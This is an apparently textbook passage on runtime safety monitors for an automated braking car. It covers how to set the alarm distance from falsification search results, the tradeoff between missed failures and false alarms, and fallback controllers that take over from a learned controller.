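Setting r to the distance of the closest violation found by a search can be dangerous, because that distance is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest failure. In the earlier bisection example with the missed failure, r would be 0.38, so the alarm would sound only once the distance reached 0.33. At a friction of 0.54 and the normal delay, the distance is 0.325, so the monitor would not sound the alarm even though the car would overshoot its limit by 2.8 m.

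With a true lower bound, the ball is a cautious choice, but it raises false alarms. At normal friction and a delay of 0.6 s, the distance is 0.2 and the alarm sounds, although the car would stop with 7.5 m to spare. The alarm would also sound at a friction of 0.95, where the car stops sooner than usual. An engineer who is sure that extra grip is harmless can leave it out of the distance. A learned map of the failure boundary could also replace the ball. It would raise fewer false alarms but might miss real failures.

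A monitor can react only to changes it can measure in time. Worn brakes or a heavier load develop slowly enough for it to detect over many stops, but it can measure how slippery a patch of ice is only once the car has started to brake or steer on it.

The system also needs a safe response to the alarm. The braking car could slow to 18 m/s, where the nearest failure is at a distance of 0.42 instead of 0.265. For ships, Müller and colleagues suggest developing a fallback controller that provably follows the rules and takes over whenever the learned controller proposes an action that would break them.
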